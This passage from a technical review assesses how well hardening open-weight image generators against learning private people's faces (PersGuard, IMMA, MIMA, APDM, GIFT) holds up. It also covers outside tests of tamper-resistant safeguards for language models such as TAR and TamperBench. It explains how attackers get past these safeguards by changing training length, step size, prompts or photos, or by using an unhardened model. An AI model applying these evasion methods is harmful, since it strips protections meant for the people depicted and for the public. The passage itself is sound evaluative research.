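The protected pictures probably retain little of the real person's likeness. They scored 0.5 for similarity to that person, but the unprotected pictures scored about 0.6 for similarity to Superman without looking like him. Testing with a face recognizer would have settled whether the likeness remained.

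The attacker in these experiments fine-tuned for only 50 steps, compared with 1,000 in the tests of Anti-DreamBooth, and a backdoor that depends on small weight changes is more vulnerable to longer training. Textual Inversion also got around much of the protection, reaching a similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.79 on an unprotected model. PersGuard suggests that a new word vector can partly bypass a trigger built into the weights.

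The basic version also depends heavily on correct guesses. A separate comparison varied what the developers knew about the attack. Version UID trains with ten rare words, several class nouns and five prompt templates, so that the trigger covers more possibilities.

| What the developer knew | PersGuard | PersGuard-UID | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's prompt and photos | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
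| The photos but not the prompt | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Nothing about the attacker's photos | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

On unfamiliar photos of the same subject, basic PersGuard did no better than perturbation defenses do against an attacker with unperturbed photos. The UID version kept a moderate effect. The scores for the five people come from the easier setting, with familiar photos, so anyone relying on PersGuard to protect a face would need UID's results on new photos of that face.

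### Many people in one model

A developer who accepts requests for protection might have to protect thousands of people in the same weights file, but the largest face test that reports a score for each person covers only five people.

The simplest way to protect several people is to run a method once for each person. Zheng and Yeh hardened one model against a castle, a chair and a guitar in turn, and it then resisted Textual Inversion on all three. But they noted that this may degrade other concepts more than hardening against a single target does. A later run can also undo an earlier one, since each is further training.

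In *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (Zheng and Yeh, 2024), they proposed a method called MIMA that protects against several concepts together. In each round it makes one copy of the model per concept and takes a simulated attack step on each. It then merges the copies into one model, and changes the original weights so that the merged model has a high loss on every concept. For the cross-attention weights that process the prompt, the merged matrix $W$ is the solution to

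$$\min_{W}\ \lVert C_{reg}W-C_{reg}W_0\rVert_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad CW=O$$

The rows of $C$ are the word vectors of the protected concepts, and $O$ contains the separate attacked copies' outputs for them. $C_{reg}$ contains the word vectors of ordinary concepts, and $W_0$ is the original matrix. The merged weights thus reproduce each attacked copy's outputs for its own concept while changing as little as possible elsewhere. MIMA averages all other weights. Because the merging problem has an exact solution, the developer can calculate how each change to the original weights would affect the merged model.

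The relearning tests used groups of two or three concepts, drawn from eight art styles and ten object classes. In one set of results, MIMA lowered DINO similarity by an average of 27% for pairs and 41% for groups of three, compared with 10% and 13% for IMMA trained on all the concepts together. The groups were small, and styles or objects differ from one another more than faces do.

PersGuard found that protecting a dog, a backpack and a toy in one model worked almost as well as protecting each alone, with similarities of 0.78, 0.62 and 0.75 instead of 0.77, 0.61 and 0.69. Protection stayed stable with more subjects from different classes but declined somewhat with more from the same class, which the paper attributes to competition for the same part of the model's representational capacity. Faces all belong to one class, and as a model learns more protected faces in advance, it may also fit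 strangers' photos better from the start. The backdoor would then fade less reliably for people who never asked for protection.

APDM and GIFT protect one subject per model. Lee and colleagues list protecting several people, and adding people to a model that already protects someone, as future work. APDM takes about nine hours on one graphics card, so protecting 1,000 people one run at a time would take that card just over a year. A large developer could manage that. The harder problem is combining the results in one model without losing the protection or the model's ability to learn other people.

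### Photos, requests and release dates

All four methods need examples of what they should block, so the developer must have pictures of the person before release. As with unlearning, a private person would have to approach each developer separately. She would also have to do so during development and send clean photos to a company she may not trust.

The developer would also have to check who is asking for protection. The PersGuard paper anticipates requests from individuals or government agencies and calls for verification and public disclosure. Without checks, anyone could submit somebody else's photos and block harmless uses of that person's likeness, or request so many protections that the model becomes worse for everyone. Lee and colleagues argue that providers should do this work because most people lack the skills and hardware to perturb their photos, and because privacy laws such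 as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation put duties on companies.

If a request arrives after release, the developer can only harden the next version and stop distributing the old one. Copies already downloaded stay unprotected. The delay may be the worst part for the person, because many people will only think of asking after somebody has made a fake picture of them.

Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, propose a way to avoid this deadline. Before release, the developer trains the model to react to photos that carry a particular protective perturbation, whoever is in them. A person could then apply a public tool to her photos years later, without contacting the developer. Kang et al. require the model to block misuse of protected photos, behave normally on unprotected ones, support perturbation tools that people already use, and keep its protection when someone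 modifies the weights.

Their experiment covers one tool, Mist, and the editing of artworks with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They trained the model to turn protected pictures into a high-contrast pattern and to keep doing so after simulated attempts to remove that behavior. Training for tamper resistance reduced the model's accuracy in reconstructing ordinary pictures from 30.9 to 25.7 decibels. As Kang and colleagues point out, this loss affects everyone who uses the model, including people who never asked for protection. The approach also has the same main weakness as perturbations, because clean photos of the person don't trigger the model's defense.

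## Testing hardened weights

An attacker who downloads a hardened model decides how to train it, and the developer never sees those decisions. Let $\theta_I$ be the hardened weights and $U(\theta_I,a)$ the likeness the attacker gets by training them in a particular way, $a$. The attacker can try several ways and keep the best result:

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ U(\theta_I,a)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ contains everything the attacker has the time, money and skill to try. Each experiment measures $U$ for one attack $a$, so a single successful attack is enough to show that hardening fails. If the attack fails, the experiment shows only that the weights resist that attack.

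### What a test has to vary

Nobody can try everything, but some changes cost an attacker almost nothing. A convincing test varies at least these:

- The length of training. Hardening may only delay learning, and a test that stops early can't distinguish a delay from a block.
- The weights that the attacker trains. Hardening that works against a LoRA add-on may fail against someone who trains the whole denoiser or only a word vector.
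- The training method. A developer who simulates DreamBooth has prepared for one method.
- The wording of the prompt, including the rare word. The protection may depend on the words the developer used instead of on the face.
- The photos. The attacker will usually have some that the developer never saw.

Each attack also needs an unhardened baseline, and harmless personalization needs a test of its own.

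### What the developers varied

The table shows which of these changes the developers of the four hardening methods tested.

| What the attacker changes | IMMA | GIFT | APDM | PersGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of training | Up to 20 passes over the pictures | Up to 2,500 steps | Not varied | Not varied (50 steps) |
| Weights trained | All, LoRA add-on, word vector | All, LoRA add-on | All, part of cross-attention | All, LoRA add-on, word vector |
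| Training method | DreamBooth with and without LoRA, Textual Inversion | DreamBooth, LoRA (pictures only) | DreamBooth, Custom Diffusion | DreamBooth with and without LoRA, Textual Inversion |
| Wording of the training prompt | Rare word | Not varied | Rare word | Rare word, class noun and sentence |
| Photos new to the developer | Only in tests with generated pictures | Yes | Yes, 4 to 12 | Yes |
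| Scores for faces | None | None | Yes | Five people, with familiar photos and prompts |
| Where protection weakened most | Full DreamBooth: similarity fell by only 12% | Art styles after about 600 steps | Another rare word: similarity of 0.40 instead of 0.14 | Basic version on new photos: 0.88 instead of 0.24 |

APDM and PersGuard are the only two of these methods with scores for faces, and neither was tested with different lengths of attacker training. At the training speed of the Anti-DreamBooth tests, the 50 steps in the PersGuard tests would take 45 seconds, and the 600 steps that GIFT withstood would take nine minutes. *PersGuard* explains that its tests stopped at 50 steps because longer training leads to overfitting, where a model copies its training photos. But an attacker can look at the pictures at several points during training and keep the best.

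The table understates how much APDM's protection weakens with a different rare word. Hardening reduced similarity to the person by 80% with the expected word, but by only 42% with another. For a dog, the reduction fell from 84% to 58%. Lee and colleagues count this as successful protection, but it suggests that the protection depends partly on the specific word used.

APDM did better in tests with altered photos. Similarity to the person was 0.14 with the original photos, 0.10 with blurred ones, and 0.17 with either mirrored photos or photos carrying Anti-DreamBooth's perturbation. The evidence for IMMA is weaker. Zheng and Yeh show pictures in which it still works on compressed photos, but they had included compressed photos in the hardening.

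For PersGuard, the choice of weights mattered most when the attacker used familiar photos and prompts. Hardening lowered similarity from 0.82 to 0.37 when the attacker used DreamBooth with LoRA, but had much less effect on Textual Inversion. The LoRA test used objects and animals, so it doesn't show whether hardening would work as well for faces.

The tests with faces mostly changed one condition at a time. An attacker would combine several by choosing a rare word, collecting photos the developer had never seen, and training until the pictures looked right. Neither APDM nor PersGuard reports a face score for all three together.

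### An outside test

Li and colleagues at Virginia Tech tested how well three methods keep Stable Diffusion 1.4 from learning artists' styles. The methods were IMMA, MIMA (its version for several concepts), and CLAMP, a newer method designed to withstand thousands of training steps. The score is the percentage by which hardening lowers similarity to the style, averaged over three image-comparison measures. A score of zero means the hardened model learns the style as well as the unhardened one. The values below are averages over five artists for IMMA and CLAMP and over four groups of artists for MIMA.

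| What the attacker changed | IMMA | CLAMP | MIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 29.5 | 20.8 |
| The training pictures | 13.3 | 21.3 | – |
| The wording of the prompt | 9.1 | 23.6 | 8.2 |
| The form of the weights, but not the model's output | 8.1 | 9.6 | – |
| The size of each training step | 3.5 | 9.2 | -5.3 |

Each change weakened the protection, and the size of the training steps mattered most. None of the four hardening developers listed step size among the settings they varied. CLAMP's result also shows that resisting long training isn't enough, because the same number of steps can have a very different effect at a different step size. Models hardened with MIMA learned the styles slightly better than unhardened ones.

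A relative score like this can mislead because it also falls when an attack works badly on the unhardened model. Li and colleagues checked for this in the step-size test and found that the hardened models really had come closer to the style.

Combining changes usually helped the attacker, but not always. When the attacker used new pictures, a new prompt and small computed changes to the pixels, IMMA's average score fell to 6.2, and the score for the painter Kelly McKernan fell from 23.6 to -1.5. But for Tyler Edlin, the new prompt alone lowered the score to 9.0, while the combination lowered it only to 12.9. A tester who runs only the combined attack may therefore miss the worst case.

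Hardening models with more varied prompts has had mixed results. When Li and colleagues used five prompts instead of one, IMMA's average under an unfamiliar prompt was 8.8, no better than before. Matching the attacker's step size during hardening didn't restore the protection either. PersGuard's developers had more success with varied prompts, perhaps because PersGuard works differently from IMMA, but no outside group has repeated the result.

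IMMA looked stronger but less useful in another test, where Abdalla and colleagues compared it with GIFT. Fine-tuning the hardened models on Van Gogh's style produced noise at every stage shown, up to 1,300 steps. But the models also learned harmless objects poorly, so part of their resistance may have come from damage to their general ability to learn.

IMMA started from models from which an erasure method had already removed the style, so the attacker was restoring something the model had once learned. In personalization, a private person's face would usually be new to the model. Li and colleagues did not test faces, so their results can't show how much protection a person would lose. They do show that testing with a developer's own attack can greatly overstate what hardening achieves.

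No known study has independently re-tested GIFT, APDM or PersGuard. Their reported results come from tests against attackers that their own developers chose. Abdalla and colleagues, who developed GIFT, warn that it "does not guarantee full immunity" and that later adaptation methods might get around it.

### Evidence from language models

Tamper-resistant safeguards for language models have had much more outside testing. They are meant to keep a chatbot refusing harmful requests, or keep dangerous knowledge out of reach, after somebody fine-tunes the model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues introduced one such method, TAR, which trains the model against simulated attacks, much as IMMA and APDM do. They concluded that TAR was the first method to withstand the attacks in their evaluation.

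Qi, Wei and colleagues soon questioned such claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) cites them for the finding that these safeguards are brittle under simple variations in fine-tuning. It also notes that earlier tests left out attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests. It ran nine kinds of attack on 21 language models, five of which had added defenses. For each attack on each model, it tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

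TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but the defended model's knowledge score was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, average harmfulness under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and didn't improve on the other two.

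The effectiveness of a defense called Booster depended heavily on the strength of the attack. After Hossain and colleagues tuned it against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps, it lowered harmfulness on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or higher. A good result for a hardened image model after 50 steps might be just as misleading, although steps in the two experiments aren't equivalent.

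Developers of these safeguards often report that they withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of training steps. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which the best resistance found by other testers was several hundred steps. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The review found only one leading open-weight language model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

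Developers of image models could borrow TamperBench's search through many configurations and its requirement that the model remain useful after the attack. For a face, this would mean that the model can still put the person in the scene the prompt describes. A similarity score alone would count copied training pictures, such as those from the GIFT model that ended up copying them, as a success for the attacker.

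### Why a face is a different problem

The comparison with language models is imperfect because a chatbot that refuses harmful requests usually still has the knowledge to answer them, so an attacker only has to change its behavior. To get a private person's likeness from a generator that has never seen her, an attacker has to supply the missing information. In that respect, teaching a generator a face is closer to teaching a language model a subject that its developer left out.

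*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters a language model's pretraining data so that the model will resist relearning what was removed. Relearning technical knowledge may require a large amount of text, whereas an image generator needs only a few photos to learn a new face. Hardening against a face therefore has to prevent learning from much less data than hardening against a field of knowledge does.

Other differences favor the defender. A slightly wrong face may look like somebody else, whereas a partly correct answer from a chatbot can still be dangerous. Protecting one person is also a narrower goal than making a model refuse every harmful request. But that person's face is similar to millions of others that users should still be able to teach the model, and the language experiments don't measure how hard it is to block one face without blocking similar ones.

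### Using a model that nobody hardened

An attacker who can use another generator doesn't need to defeat the hardening. PersGuard acknowledges that if an attacker "uses a clean one, our protection would not apply". It argues that this is less common because most malicious users lack the computing power to train a generator from scratch and rely on models from public platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai.

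The reply is right about training from scratch, but an attacker doesn't need to do that, because public platforms also distribute unhardened models. Zheng and Yeh, for example, downloaded the ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4 from Hugging Face to harden it. Anyone who kept a copy can still fine-tune it, whatever the developer releases later.

Older generators can also produce a likeness. In the Anti-DreamBooth user study, the unprotected Stable Diffusion models did so in most of their pictures. Newer generators may make more convincing pictures, but an attacker who wants to humiliate someone may not need them.

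The reply does have some force for people who take whatever model an app or a tutorial offers. How much this helps depends on what they do when it fails. Suppose a share $h$ of attackers start with a hardened model, hardening defeats a share $b$ of them, and a share $s$ of those then switch to another model and succeed. The share of attacks that hardening prevents is

$$h\,b\,(1-s)$$

If 80% of attackers start with the hardened model and hardening defeats 90% of them, it prevents 36% of attacks when half of the defeated attackers switch to an unhardened model, but only 7% when 90% of them switch. These numbers are invented, and no study has measured how many people would switch. PersGuard might encourage switching, because someone who gets Superman instead of the woman in the photos will see immediately that something is wrong. Someone who sells models of people's likenesses to attackers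 needs to find an unhardened generator only once.

### What would make hardening binding

For hardening to prevent an attack and not just redirect it, the best result across all available models has to be too poor to use:

$$\max_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\ \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ U(m,a) < \tau$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ contains every generator the attacker can get, and $\tau$ is the likeness at which a picture becomes harmful. One good unhardened model breaks this condition, however well the others resist learning the likeness.

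Every developer of a capable open generator would have to harden it for the same people. If ten developers release comparable models and each independently has a 95% chance of hardening its model properly, the chance that all ten succeed is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Unless the developers shared requests and photos, each protected person would also have to find and contact all of them.

The unhardened models already in circulation would have to disappear or become useless. Neither is likely, since developers can't recall downloaded files and the files don't get worse with age.

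Hardening would also have to survive ordinary users' changes, because users share modified versions of popular generators. This could be a particular problem for PersGuard, whose backdoor is designed to disappear when somebody fine-tunes the model on an unprotected subject. If that user then publishes the whole modified model, it may no longer protect the people the original did. The published tests do not cover this case.

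Finally, developers would need a separate measure for open-weight generators that accept a reference photo, because those don't need fine-tuning.

These conditions are easier to meet when a company runs personalization on its own servers. It controls the model, the training method and the number of steps, so it could keep every customer within the conditions the developers tested. But the company can also check the photos and refuse the request, which may be simpler than hardening the model.

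Hardening open weights could matter most when a model can do something that no earlier open model could. An attacker who needed the new ability would have no substitute until somebody released a comparable model without the protection. PersGuard separately hardened four versions of Stable Diffusion, from 1.5 to 3.5, with similar results on objects and animals, so newer designs don't seem to rule out the method.
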